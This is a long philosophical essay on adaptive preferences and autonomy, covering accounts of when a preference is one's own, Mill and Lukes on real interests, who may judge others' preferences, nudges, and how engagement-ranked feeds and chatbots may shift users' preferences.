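The table applies each account to one version of each case. In these versions, the fox sincerely believes the grapes are sour. The composer knows why she came to prefer philosophy and is glad she did. The underfed woman fully endorses eating last and knows who taught her to. The ice-cream buyer hasn't heard about the adverts. The first row considers only endorsement, not Dworkin's further requirement of independence.

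| Account | Fox | Composer | Underfed woman | Ice-cream buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-order endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | His own, if he is glad not to want the grapes | Her own | Her own | Her own, if she is happy to want ice cream |
| Acceptance of its history (Christman) | Not his own, if he would disown it on learning its cause | Her own | Her own, unless her upbringing distorts her reflection | Her own, unless she would reject it on learning its cause |
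| No covert influence (Colburn) | Not his own | Her own | Passes this test | Not her own |
| No shaping by injustice (Enoch) | Passes this test | Passes this test | Not fully her own | Not fully her own, if the cinema wronged her in some further way |
| Content, self-regard or power (Stoljar, Benson, Oshana) | No objection | No objection | Not her own on Stoljar's view; Oshana would doubt that she is an autonomous person | No objection |

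The composer passes every test even though her preference is adaptive, so an adaptive preference can be a person's own. Most people would also want a test that the underfed woman and the ice-cream buyer both fail, but none of the five clearly rules out both. Colburn and Enoch each claim to have found one way a preference can fail to be autonomous, not every way, so someone can accept both tests. The combination is more convincing than either test alone, though the farmer's daughter whose crops failed would still pass it if she knew what hunger had done to her expectations.

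A preference that someone else instilled can also become a person's own. Enoch suggests that she might have to understand what was wrong with how she acquired it and then endorse it from motives that don't have the same defect. Mikhail Valdman goes further and thinks that origins don't matter. On his view, a desire is autonomous if and only if the person has deliberately decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* argues that both his view and theories that require the right origins are too demanding, because many autonomous desires have neither the right origins nor such a decision behind them. Colburn's geneticist, who never weighed up her career, is an example.

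Deliberation seems more necessary when injustice has shaped the preference, and also harder to do well. If the underfed woman judges the rule about eating last only by the standards she grew up with, her approval does little to show that the preference is her own. Suppose instead that she spends some years in a city where she eats as much as the men do and nobody minds, comes to see why her village has the rule, and then goes home and chooses to follow it. Many people would still wish she didn't, but it would be much harder to say the choice wasn't hers.

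## Does autonomy keep what people want in line with what is good for them?

If the underfed woman moves to a city for some years, she can compare two ways of eating and may find that the old one never suited her. Several philosophers have thought that autonomy has this effect more generally. A person who runs her own life can look into her options, notice when a way of living fails her and try another, so her wants should move towards what is good for her. One can set out this convergence thesis as an argument:

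1. If a preference does not serve a person, living by it usually gives her some sign of this, such as exhaustion, boredom or the sight of other people doing better.
2. An autonomous person can notice such signs, find out about alternatives and change course.
3. Someone who can do these things will tend to drop preferences that do not serve her and keep those that do.
4. Therefore, an autonomous person's subjective interests will tend to converge with her objective interests.

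The word "tend" allows for exceptions, so one free person who chooses badly doesn't refute the thesis. But each premise can fail. A smoker in 1920 might have felt fine for decades. Jayamma may know that the brick kiln is bad for her but have nowhere else to go. The underfed woman may notice her hunger but take it as proof that she is a good wife rather than as a sign of harm.

Somebody could in principle check the thesis, because it is about what real people do over time, whereas Railton's theory is about what an imaginary adviser would want for them.

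### Mill's experiments

Mill gave the thesis its best-known defence. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he accepted that customs are evidence of what other people have learned from experience and deserve some deference. But he gave three reasons for not simply following them. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misunderstood it. They may have understood it correctly, but the lesson may not suit someone with an unusual character or circumstances. And even if a custom is good and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop their own judgment.

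The first two reasons, which concern error, apply well to the underfed woman. The rule that wives eat last may reflect what men have found convenient, and the women of her village have never tried anything else.

Mill's remedy was to let people try things. *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being* argues that because people are fallible, there should be "different experiments of living", as long as nobody injures others. Other people can learn from an experiment without repeating it. If one wife eats her fill and her household gets on well, her neighbours can see that. But she suffers if it goes badly, and few women will try it in a village that shuns those who do. Some experiments, such as having a child, can't be undone.

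The thesis also requires that people can keep choosing. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall finds a tension in Mill's remarks about Mormon women, who on Mill's account entered polygamous marriages freely but ended up in a kind of slavery. Wall distinguishes a life in which someone keeps making her own decisions from one she only chose autonomously at the start. A wife who chose freely at eighteen and can't leave at thirty has no way to act on what she has learned. Mill's condition that dissatisfied women be able to leave therefore matters more for correcting mistakes than how freely they married.

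### What a free choice reveals

In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher Wayne Sumner argued that a person's welfare consists in her being happy with her life, provided that she is informed and her happiness is autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, illustrates the requirement to be informed with a businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children were after favours and his partner was robbing the firm. He counts as uninformed because the truth might have changed his view of how his life was going.

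The second requirement excludes happiness that results from things like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner had in mind people like the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife who say they are satisfied. He thought the problem was that they had "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", not that their values were objectively mistaken.

Sumner's theory supports only part of the convergence thesis. If a woman formed her values freely and knows the facts, Sumner takes her word for how her life is going, so there is no further standard for her wants to converge on. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. If the woman did not form her values freely, Sumner can say that her satisfaction is a poor measure of her welfare, but this doesn't tell us how well off she is.

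Petersen also has a counterexample to the information requirement. A stranger points a gun at someone's head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so the victim's terror rested on a false belief, and by Sumner's rule it did not reduce her welfare, which is hard to accept. The autonomy requirement seems to have a similar problem, because indoctrination is a better reason to distrust someone's contentment than to distrust her misery. If a girl's upbringing has made her deeply ashamed to eat in front of men, the shame makes her life worse even though she had no say in the standard behind it.

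In *Power* (1974, much enlarged in 2005), Steven Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He therefore needed an account of interests. Because a social system may itself produce people's wants, he identified their real interests with what they would want if they were able to choose. B has to make this choice "under conditions of relative autonomy", and in particular independently of A, for example by taking part in democratic politics.

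Lukes thought this gave real interests an empirical basis, since one can look for places or periods in which A's power is weaker. He drew on political scientist Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring, equally polluted cities in Indiana with similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Lukes also cited people at the bottom of the Indian caste system who left Hinduism when they had the chance, including the Untouchables who converted to Buddhism en masse in 1956.

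The steelworkers of Gary may have wanted clean air all along but feared for their jobs. Lukes himself later described them as having to trade pollution against employment, and said their real interest lay in nationwide pollution controls, so that no town would lose out by acting. On that description, they resemble the mother who agrees to her daughter's marriage because she can't feed the girl. Greater independence from U.S. Steel would have changed what they could safely ask for, but perhaps not what they wanted.

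Benton, an early critic of Lukes, objected that an outsider still has to decide what B would choose if free of A's power. He also asked how anyone could tell when enough of that power had gone, or whether a third party had taken A's place. Lukes said he could have supported his view with the women's groups of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly gave up traditions of deference. He thought their change of mind would be compelling evidence if nobody else was putting pressure on them. But a sceptic could call the government programme there a third party.

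By 2005 Lukes no longer thought there was a single correct set of real interests. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and that the researcher has to justify the choice. A study of compromise between classes might use material interests, while a study of women's seclusion might use basic capabilities. He kept the notion of real interests, as his interviewer at the Vienna institute IWM (2021) remarked.

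The political theorist William Connolly, whose definition of interests Lukes endorsed, added experience as a requirement. In his definition, one policy is more in a person's interests than another if she would choose its results for herself after experiencing the results of both. G. W. Smith (1981), in *Must Radicals be Marxists?*, finds a similar test in Lukes's earlier work on alienation and compares it with Mill's *Utilitarianism*, in which people who have experienced two pleasures judge which is higher.

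If Jayamma can't picture herself as a forewoman, trying the job would help her judge it. But experience can also change the person judging, which may be why former and current colostomy patients disagree. Connolly's test gives a clear answer only if people who have tried both options mostly agree, whichever they are living with now.

### Evidence, means or part

Autonomy could be connected to a person's good in at least three ways:

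- It could be evidence. If she chose something autonomously, there is more reason to think it good for her than if somebody pushed her into it.
- It could be a means. If she can choose and revise, she is more likely to end up with things that are good for her.
- It could be part of her good. Running her own life would then make her better off in one respect, whatever she does with it.

The convergence thesis is the claim about means, applied over a long enough period. If it is true, it also gives some support to the claim about evidence, because a person's choices deserve more trust once she has had time to correct her mistakes. The idea that autonomy is part of a good life does not support the thesis, because a man who insists on running a bookshop his own way may have whatever good there is in autonomy and still lose his savings.

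Many philosophers nevertheless accept that autonomy is part of a person's good. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) starts by assuming that, other things being equal, a life is better for being shaped by the person's own values and choices. Wall assumes the same, and holds that autonomy benefits people whether or not they care about it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took a stricter view, quoted by Penner in *Taking Raz Seriously*, that autonomy "is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". If so, the bookseller gains from running his own shop only because selling books is worthwhile, and a man who ran his own protection racket would gain nothing from being in charge. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong. In any case, Raz's claim can't explain how autonomy would lead someone to pursue something good, because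 it assumes she is already doing so.

### Young's objection

In 1978 R. A. Young objected that Lukes had no good reason to think people free of others' power would act in their own interests. If they always did, only power could lead people to act against their interests. But people also harm themselves through ignorance, laziness and bad temper. A smoker in 1920, for example, could harm his health out of ignorance without anyone dominating him.

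*Must Radicals be Marxists?* replies that Young has misread Lukes. People can autonomously act against their interests, but those interests must have some basis in their autonomous preferences. Suppose a man strongly prefers to be fit at sixty, and nobody has pressed this preference on him. His interest in fitness rests on that preference. He freely skips his exercise every evening, and so acts against that interest.

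The reply answers Young, but it doesn't support the convergence thesis. If a person's interests are defined as what she would autonomously prefer, the two match by definition, and nobody could discover that freedom brings them together. Whether free people live in ways that are good for them remains an open question, and the example of the man who skips his exercise suggests that they often don't.

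An objective-list theorist wouldn't accept the definition. Lukes uses the example of fundamentalist Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe it violates God's will and would damn them. He argues that a person's interests can conflict, since her deepest values may oppose her basic needs. Some of these believers may have thought hard about their faith and be under no pressure. Making them freer would not obviously change their minds, although it would help any who feared what the congregation would say.

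### Good lives that nobody chose

People can also come to want what is good for them with very little autonomy. Suppose a girl's aunt thinks she would make a good nurse. The aunt hides the brochures for every other course, praises the girl whenever she is kind and arranges a placement at a hospital. The girl becomes a nurse, does it well and loves it. Her subjective and objective interests match, but she did little to bring this about.

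Wall describes a purer case, in which someone has no significant options but happens to get exactly the life she would have picked. He thinks her life still lacks something, because she has no control over it. That is a reason to think autonomy is part of her good, but it leaves open whether autonomy would have brought her anything else. For the nurse, the match between her wants and her good depended on her aunt being right and being there, so the practical disadvantage may appear only later. If she injures her back at forty-five and her aunt is dead, she will have to choose new work with little practice in asking what she wants.

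To correct a mistake, a person also needs another option. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy*, list Raz's three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and has only trivial choices. Wall adds that nobody pushed or tricked him, so bad luck alone can make a life less autonomous. This helps explain the case of the farmer's daughter whose crops failed, since she had few options even though nobody had wronged her.

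Whether a range of options is adequate depends on more than its size. Wall points out that some options are so enticing that people tend to take them whenever they can. Adding one may leave a person less able to live as she intends. His extreme example is the song of the sirens, which nobody who hears it can resist. People also have good reason to close off options by making commitments, as they do when they marry. But they need to be able to revise their plans when they meet something new, which may also be enticing. Wall argues, against Raz, that some people need access to bad options for their range to be adequate. Someone who has tried a bad option, or watched a friend try it, has also learned something about it.

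The need for options is a serious problem for the convergence thesis, because people adapt their preferences mostly when they have few options. That is when someone who notices that her life is going badly can do least about it and, on Elster's account, is most strongly tempted to stop noticing.

### Correcting mistakes

The thesis is easier to defend as a claim about correcting errors. Autonomy gives people a chance to find and drop preferences that do not serve them, but how good that chance is depends on their circumstances. To illustrate how much circumstances could matter, suppose that each person in a large group has one bad preference, and that each year she notices and drops it with probability *p*. After *n* years, the share of these preferences dropped is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. After five years, that share is 83% if *p* is 0.30, but only 23% if *p* is 0.05.

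The slower group may be just as thoughtful. Suppose half the people in both groups notice the problem in a given year. If 60% of those who notice can do something about it, *p* is 0.30. If only 10% can, *p* is 0.05. More reflection would help the second group little, but a second employer in town might help a great deal.

People's surroundings can also give them new bad preferences. Suppose that each year a share *p* of the people with a bad preference replace it with a good one, while 5% of the people with the good preference pick up the bad one. The share of people with the bad preference then settles at 0.05/(*p* + 0.05), which is 14% if *p* is 0.30 and 50% if *p* is 0.05. If the surroundings become more persuasive and the 5% rises to 15%, a third of people end up with the bad preference even when *p* is 0.30. So people can keep correcting their mistakes without their wants ever fully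 matching what is good for them.

These probabilities are made up, and real ones would vary between people and between preferences. Someone may realise within weeks that a job bores her, but smoking takes decades to do its damage. A woman who never learned to read may get no sign of what she is missing. Getting used to a hardship can also remove the unhappiness that would have prompted a change, although the colostomy patients still wanted a cure.

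Mistaken standards are harder to correct than mistakes about facts or feelings. The woman with the dull job wants an interesting one, so her boredom counts against the job by her own standards. But the underfed woman may not see her hunger as a reason to stop eating last, and having more options would not in itself change that.

### Autonomy at risk online

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (*Moral Philosophy and Politics*), uses autonomy to explain what is wrong with how many social media platforms select posts and adverts. In the article's example, Alice means to spend her free evenings learning French. A site called Sharely shows her photos of friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her own life, then shows her an advert for concert tickets, and she buys two. Sharely's algorithm, which is trained to increase time on the site and clicks on adverts, has learned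 that people like Alice respond to this sequence in the evening.

Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude, and Graff doubts that one can reliably find it in the company, its employees or the algorithm behind online influence. Graff proposes instead that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. This makes the wrong a form of negligence. Similarly, someone responsible for exposing people to asbestos wrongs them whether or not they get cancer.

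On Graff's account, autonomy requires that a person can act for normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of what she does, and that her decisions fit her broader commitments and plans. A platform could undermine this in four ways. It could show users fake news, which gives them only apparent reasons. Heavy use could weaken the attention and memory they need to weigh reasons. A well-timed advert could exploit a passing mood and draw them away from their plans. Constant comparison with more popular people could lower their self-esteem, making it harder to stick to any plan.

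Graff acknowledges that the examples are mostly illustrative and that the findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive. According to a leaked Facebook document from 2017, for example, the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", but Facebook denied using this to target adverts. Graff's argument requires that users be substantially less autonomous with these algorithms than without them. Graff gives good reasons to expect this but no measurements, so the comparison with asbestos is a little generous, since researchers have measured what asbestos does to people.

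The best of these reasons is that training rewards the algorithms for clicks and time spent, whether or not they gave the user a good reason to click. Training corrects Sharely's algorithm when it is wrong about what Alice will click on, but nothing corrects it when it is wrong about what would be good for her. In the terms of the illustration, such a system could both give people new bad preferences faster and make them slower to notice the ones they have.

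The requirement that decisions fit a person's plans has to allow for mistaken plans. Alice may have taken up French to impress somebody, and a few concerts may show her that she is happier out with friends. That would be a Millian experiment, even though an advertiser started it. Graff accepts that autonomous people change their commitments after new experiences, and that a single evening hardly matters. The concern is a long series of evenings chosen in passing moods. Telling Alice why she is seeing an advert could help her judge whether it gives her a reason to go out, but she might still act on that reason at the expense of plans she cares about more.

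It is also unclear whether someone like the underfed woman is autonomous on Graff's account. Her decisions fit her commitments perfectly, so only the requirement about normative reasons could count against her autonomy. Graff deliberately leaves open what makes something a normative reason. If a person's reasons depend on what she would want after rational deliberation, the underfed woman may meet the requirement by deliberating according to the standards she grew up with. If they don't depend on her wants, she may fail it. But then autonomy by definition includes the ability to recognise what is worth doing, so it would be no surprise that autonomous people tend to want what is good for them.

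A loss of autonomy also does not necessarily make Alice worse off. Graff takes no position on whether autonomy is valuable in itself or only for what it brings. If it is valuable in itself, choosing her evenings on passing moods for a year was bad for her in one way, even if she enjoyed every concert. If it is only a means, someone would have to find out whether going to the concerts was worse for her than learning French would have been.

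## Who may judge that another person's preferences are distorted?

On Lukes's account of real interests, an outsider has to decide what people would want if they were free of others' power. In 1981 the sociologist Ted Benton called the resulting difficulty the paradox of emancipation. Many socialists hoped that workers would free themselves, but also believed that capitalism had shaped what workers wanted. If socialists followed the workers' present wants, little would change. If they acted on their own view of the workers' real interests, they would be deciding for the workers, which looks like another form of domination.

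The belief that unfree people must win their own freedom has a long history. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, finds it among Black abolitionists such as Frederick Douglass, in the rules that Marx drafted for the International Workingmen's Association in 1864, and in the writings of the South African activist Steve Biko. A common explanation for why the oppressed have not already freed themselves is that false beliefs, which happen to suit their rulers, hide their interests from them. Roberts calls this explanation worthless and says it does nothing to help people who are trying to become free.

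There are other explanations. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant. Roberts points out that La Boétie's answers don't require anyone to choose their own domination, because some people help the tyrant dominate others in return for a share of the plunder. A village could work similarly if each mother-in-law makes her son's wife eat last and no wife can change the rule alone. A wife who complies may have sound preferences that nobody needs to correct. Benton's paradox is harder to avoid if she agrees with the rule.

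### Objections from the people judged

Uma Narayan, who objected to treating the Pirzadi women as dupes, also objects to seeing women in other cultures as prisoners of customs that men force on them. In her view, a custom offers a woman some things she wants and some she doesn't, and she lacks the power to take only the parts she wants. Eating last might bring her a good reputation, peace with her mother-in-law and support from her sons in old age. Philosophers often call this "bargaining with patriarchy", and an outsider can easily assume that a woman who makes such a bargain believes in the custom.

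The philosopher Alison Jaggar has criticised Western philosophers for blaming poor women's troubles on local culture while paying too little attention to how rich countries help keep those women poor. She also objects to how Nussbaum justifies her list of capabilities. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) explains that Nussbaum consults people's desires, but if they conflict with her moral argument, she may conclude that "what the majority desires here is wrong". Jaggar wanted the justification to depend more on the process by which people reach agreement.

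These criticisms are good reasons to distrust a visitor's first impression, but they don't show that nobody's preferences are distorted. Women who live under a custom sometimes criticise it, and they know far more about it than a visitor does. Women living under the same custom also disagree about it, so a visitor who defers to them still has to decide which ones to listen to.

In 2009 the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes made a similar objection on behalf of disabled people. On her reading, Nussbaum's approach treats a physical disability as the lack of a basic good, so a disabled life must be worse than an otherwise similar life without the disability. Anyone who prefers the disabled life therefore prefers something worse because her options are limited, which makes her preference adaptive. If a blind woman said she was glad to be blind, a theorist could treat this as a sign of how well she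 had adapted, and nothing she said could count as evidence against him.

Evidence from the colostomy patients doesn't settle this dispute, because they liked their lives but still wanted a cure, while Barnes is defending people who don't want one. Her own test is whether a preference comes from a fact about the person, such as her sex or sexuality, or from a social wrong. A gay man may be glad to be gay even though other people make his life harder for it, and nobody should attribute that to adaptation. Barnes thinks disability is also a fact about the person, whereas a hostage's attachment to her kidnapper results from a wrong.

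Begon agrees that dismissing disabled people's satisfaction would be insulting, but thinks Barnes is uncharitable to Nussbaum, who insisted that disabled people could have the full range of central capabilities. The capability to use one's senses, for example, need not mean all five. Begon also thinks Barnes's test treats disabilities as too similar. Deafness is disabling mostly because of how hearing people organise schools and workplaces, but chronic pain would be disabling in any society.

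### What someone wants and what she is owed

Begon distinguishes two senses of "adaptive" in response to the complaint that the word calls people's rationality into question. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, probably because she formed it irrationally. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what she and other people are entitled to. Begon's examples show that a preference can be adaptive in one sense but not the other.

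| | Good guide to the person's interests | Poor guide to the person's interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No problem for justice | Someone who wants enough to eat | The fox, who would be better off wanting and reaching the grapes but has no right to them |
| Poor guide to what justice owes | A widow who goes hungry so that her children will thrive and can look after her later | A hostage who doesn't want to be freed |

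The widow may be entirely rational. She may care more about her children than about herself, or expect them to support her in old age. But a government would be wrong to conclude that widows need less food than widowers, or that another widow, who has no children, should also get less. It can therefore refuse to let the first widow's preference decide how it distributes food without claiming to know her interests better than she does.

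Begon decides whether a preference is justice adaptive by asking whether the person had the central capabilities, at least to a minimum level, when she formed it. Suppose a nun and a poor village woman both prefer to own almost nothing. If the nun knew other ways of living and chose this one without pressure, her preference can count as evidence of what people need. The village woman's can't if she never had the chance to own anything. Begon does not require either woman to value property, which avoids a circularity she finds in Nussbaum's approach, where people's views about the list of central capabilities seem to count only if they already agree with it.

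In this theory, preferences help determine which opportunities everybody should have, and they also determine whether a particular person uses hers. Begon excludes justice-adaptive preferences only when deciding which opportunities everybody should have. If the underfed woman has never had enough to eat, her contentment is no reason to take food off the list of those opportunities, but she can still refuse a meal.

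Somebody must still write the list, and people who have never had an opportunity get no say in whether to remove it from the list. A deaf man who has never had access to meaningful work may come to think that work is unimportant, and Begon wouldn't count his view until he has had the chance. But someone with a condition that rules out a central capability for life may never get a say about it. Begon thinks such cases are rare, since people who accept severe paralysis or constant pain seldom deny that moving freely or avoiding pain matters, although she knew of no research on the question. She also argues that a few people with very unusual experience shouldn't be able to veto what everyone else is owed. That seems right as a rule for sharing out resources. It doesn't remove Benton's paradox, but it limits what outsiders have to judge, since they can decide what to offer the woman without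 deciding whether her wants are really hers.

### Khader's joint inquiry

Suppose a nurse at a village clinic weighs a woman, finds that she is dangerously thin, and hears that she eats last because that is what a good wife does. The nurse suspects that the woman's preferences are distorted.

Khader thinks that public institutions should sometimes intervene in such cases, but that they should work out with the person what is wrong and what would help. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this a deliberative perfectionist approach. It is perfectionist because it relies on an idea of what makes a life go well, and deliberative because the people concerned help to refine and apply that idea. In the clinic it might go like this:

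1. The nurse starts with a deliberately vague idea of a decent life, which people from very different cultures could accept. It includes having enough to eat.
2. The woman's hunger conflicts with this idea. The nurse suspects that deprivation helped to produce her preference, and that she would want something else in better conditions.
3. The nurse asks what she gains by eating last, what she would lose by eating more and what she would want if she could eat more without losing it.
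4. Her answers may show that the suspicion was mistaken, or that the nurse's idea of a decent life needs changing. If the suspicion survives, the two of them look for a remedy that she can accept.

The nurse could learn why the woman doesn't eat more by asking her, but not by weighing her. The woman might say that she would gladly eat more if her mother-in-law didn't find out. In that case she would be bargaining, and a meal at the clinic might solve the problem. Or she might say that going without food is her only way of showing her sons that she loves them, and the nurse could then ask whether they would notice anything else she did.

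The approach has more trouble if the woman says that women simply deserve less. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it aims to achieve oppressed women's deeply held desires for flourishing. If the woman has such a desire, the nurse can appeal to it and help her act on it, but if the nurse merely assumes that she has one, an outsider is again deciding what she really wants. The two are also unequal. The nurse can go home afterwards and controls the clinic's food, which gives the woman a reason to say whatever the nurse seems to want to hear.

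### West's protection of how interests form

The political theorist David West thought that Lukes, despite wanting people to be free, left the social critic in the best position to say what an oppressed group's real interests were. West held that people can ascribe interests only to themselves. He therefore suggested that a critic should look at the practices through which people form and discover their interests, and identify power by its unwanted intrusion on those practices.

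To apply this, the nurse would first find out where the village women work out what they want. They may do so while fetching water, cooking for a wedding or visiting their mothers. West was interested in what people actually do, not in an imaginary debate among ideal reasoners. He thought the whole person takes part in forming interests, not only the intellect, so a woman may learn more from an evening of eating with her sisters than from any argument about equality.

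Next, the nurse would look for intrusions the women don't want. A woman's husband might forbid her to visit her sisters, or her mother-in-law might come to every appointment and answer for her. The nurse could arrange to see her alone, or help the women find a place to meet. Finally, the nurse would have to accept the women's conclusions. If they talked for a year and still decided to eat last, the nurse could disagree with them but couldn't declare that eating last was against their real interests.

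This procedure lets the outsider do more than name other people's interests. But the word "unwanted" is a problem, because the woman may want her mother-in-law at every appointment as a result of being brought up to defer to older women. If the nurse accepts this, she doesn't challenge the influence that probably did most to shape the woman. If the nurse insists that a free woman in her position would not want the supervision, the problem in Lukes's view returns, this time about how the woman wants to form her interests.

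West recognised that interests can only form in society, so there is no version of a woman untouched by society to recover. His approach is therefore most useful against influences that the women themselves can identify and resent, such as husbands who keep them from meeting.

### Enoch's reasons for leaving people alone

Enoch is more willing to say that the preference isn't fully the woman's own, but he separates that judgement from any decision to interfere. His argument gives the nurse four questions to answer in order:

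1. Is eating last the best of the options she has? If so, her choice keeps its full claim to respect.
2. If it isn't, did injustice shape her preference? If so, the value of non-alienation gives others less reason, or none, to leave her choice alone.
3. Is there some other reason to interfere? That the preference isn't fully hers is not in itself a reason. Her health might be.
4. Does that reason outweigh the practical costs, the risk of having answered the earlier questions wrongly, and her sovereignty over what she eats?

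Someone who chooses the best of several bad options hasn't agreed to have only those options. If a woman accepts hunger because the alternative is disgrace, her consent doesn't show that her village was fair to leave her only those two choices.

Enoch calls his answer to the second question dangerous, and critics of the term "adaptive" would agree. He replies that his answer insults nobody, since the fault lies in the woman's situation and she may be fully responsible for what she does. He adds that philosophers can look for the truth without publicizing it. These replies address hurt feelings better than they address Barnes's complaint, which is about whose testimony counts. A clinic that discounts what its patients say wrongs them in much the same way whether it does so quietly or openly.

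Answering the second question also requires a view about which upbringings are unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* warns that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about whether lives of obedience or lower status are bad when someone freely embraces them. Enoch doesn't think this disagreement obliges governments to stay neutral, though he accepts that governments may sometimes have to compromise to keep the peace.

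He is also cautious about how much outsiders can know, but points out that caution is not always a reason to do nothing. If the nurse waits until the woman's history is clear, the woman may become seriously ill. Enoch does not say in his article how much the woman's sovereignty should weigh against that danger, and the answer to the fourth question may depend on this.

### "As judged by themselves"

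In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a kind of paternalism that steers people's choices without removing any options. Its aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This seems to avoid Benton's paradox, because the people being steered make the final judgment about whether they are better off.

Judging an intervention by the person's own view sometimes works well. If the woman wants to take iron tablets but keeps forgetting, the nurse can send a reminder. She wanted the tablets beforehand and will presumably be glad afterwards. But suppose the nurse replaces the family's sack of grain with equal packets, each labelled with a name. The woman can still give hers away, but the label makes this less automatic. Beforehand, she thinks equal packets are improper and will make her a worse wife. After a year of eating more, she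 feels stronger, no longer thinks the packets are improper, and says she is better off.

Suppose a preacher puts up posters praising wives who eat the least. The woman likes the idea. A year later she eats even less, is proud of it and also says she is better off. If her later judgment decides the matter, both the packets and the posters meet the standard, because each helped shape the preferences she uses to judge it. Sunstein has acknowledged that when a nudge shapes people's later preferences, the standard may not identify a single best policy.

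A stricter rule would require her approval both before and after the influence. That would protect her from many unwelcome influences, but here it would rule out the packets, which she disliked at first, and allow the posters, which she liked throughout. The rule gives an advantage to whatever agrees with the standards she already has. Full information might not help either, because she might judge it by those same standards.

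Her judgments are still useful evidence. If she objects to the packets beforehand and still objects after using them for a year, the nurse has a strong reason to stop. Her approval is weaker evidence when the nudge may have produced it.

### Adding options, talking and overriding

Much of the disagreement over who may judge comes from treating every response to a preference that may be distorted as the same kind of act. The nurse could offer the woman a meal, talk to her about why she eats last, or make her eat, and each of these needs a different justification.

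Adding an option requires the least knowledge of her mind. If everyone is entitled to enough food, as Begon and Nussbaum hold, the clinic can offer her a meal without deciding whether her preference is adaptive, irrational or her own. Enoch similarly argues that by the time she has to choose whether to go hungry, the state may already have failed to give her decent options. A legislature can decide to provide them, and the women who would use them should help design them. A badly designed option can do harm, for instance if her husband gives her less food at home because he knows the clinic feeds her. She may also not use a good one. Khader discusses women who gained access to small loans and still preferred a subordinate place in the family. If that place brings a woman recognition she can't get elsewhere, money alone may not change her mind, but she is still entitled to the loan.

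The nurse needs some reason for suspicion to start a conversation, but not proof. The nurse may be wrong about her and can find out by asking. To avoid pressuring her, the nurse should explain why the question has come up, let her end the discussion and make sure that her food doesn't depend on her answers. Someone from the village who used to eat last but no longer does might handle this conversation better.

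To override her choice, someone would need to show that the harm is serious, that she isn't already choosing the best option she has, that the intervention would work, and that its benefits justify violating her sovereignty. Forcing her to eat would almost certainly fail this test. It would humiliate her and leave the rule about wives unchanged, and she might go hungry again as soon as the nurse left. Overriding a choice is easier to defend when it is brief and meant to restore the person's ability to choose, as when doctors treat someone too delirious from hunger to understand what is happening.

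A law against withholding food from a wife would mostly restrict husbands. It would protect a woman who wants to eat more, but it might also override the consent of a woman who agrees to eat less. Lawmakers would have to consider whether she would lose her place in the household if the police enforced the law. School meals for her daughter raise fewer of these problems, because the girl may not yet have learned to want less food than her brothers.

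## Do recommender systems and chatbots change what their users want?

A recommender system chooses what to show each person, such as the next video on YouTube or the top posts on Facebook, from more material than anyone could look through. A chatbot writes replies to one person at a time. Companies adjust both using records of what people click on, watch or rate highly, so what users want affects what they see, which may in turn change what they want. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by using such a system.

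Much of the research on this question measures something other than a preference shift. Suppose a man who has never cared about running begins to see running videos in his feed. At least four things could happen:

- His behaviour changes. He watches the videos, perhaps only because they come first.
- His beliefs change. He comes to think that most men his age can run ten kilometres.
- His preferences change. He would now rather run on a Sunday morning than work in his garden, which he used to prefer.
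- He acquires a preference that he would reject on reflection. He would rather run, but when he thinks about how this started and what it is doing to his knees, he wishes he didn't want to.

He could watch the videos for months without ever wanting to run. He could also come to love running and, after thinking it over, be very glad that his preferences changed.

### What feeds show and what users say they want

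Most social media feeds rank posts by how likely the user is to respond to them. The philosopher Brown (2025) gives a simplified formula in *Recommended Selves*. It adds the probability that the user will like a post, 3 times the probability that he will comment, 10 times the probability that he will share it and 4 times his expected viewing time. It subtracts points if the post is likely to be clickbait or low-quality news, or to come from a fake account.

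Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it. Leaving out viewing time, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46. He has a 5% chance of liking an infuriating political post, a 20% chance of commenting on it and a 5% chance of sharing it. That post scores 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.15, so he sees it first.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this sort of ranking with what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read these tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

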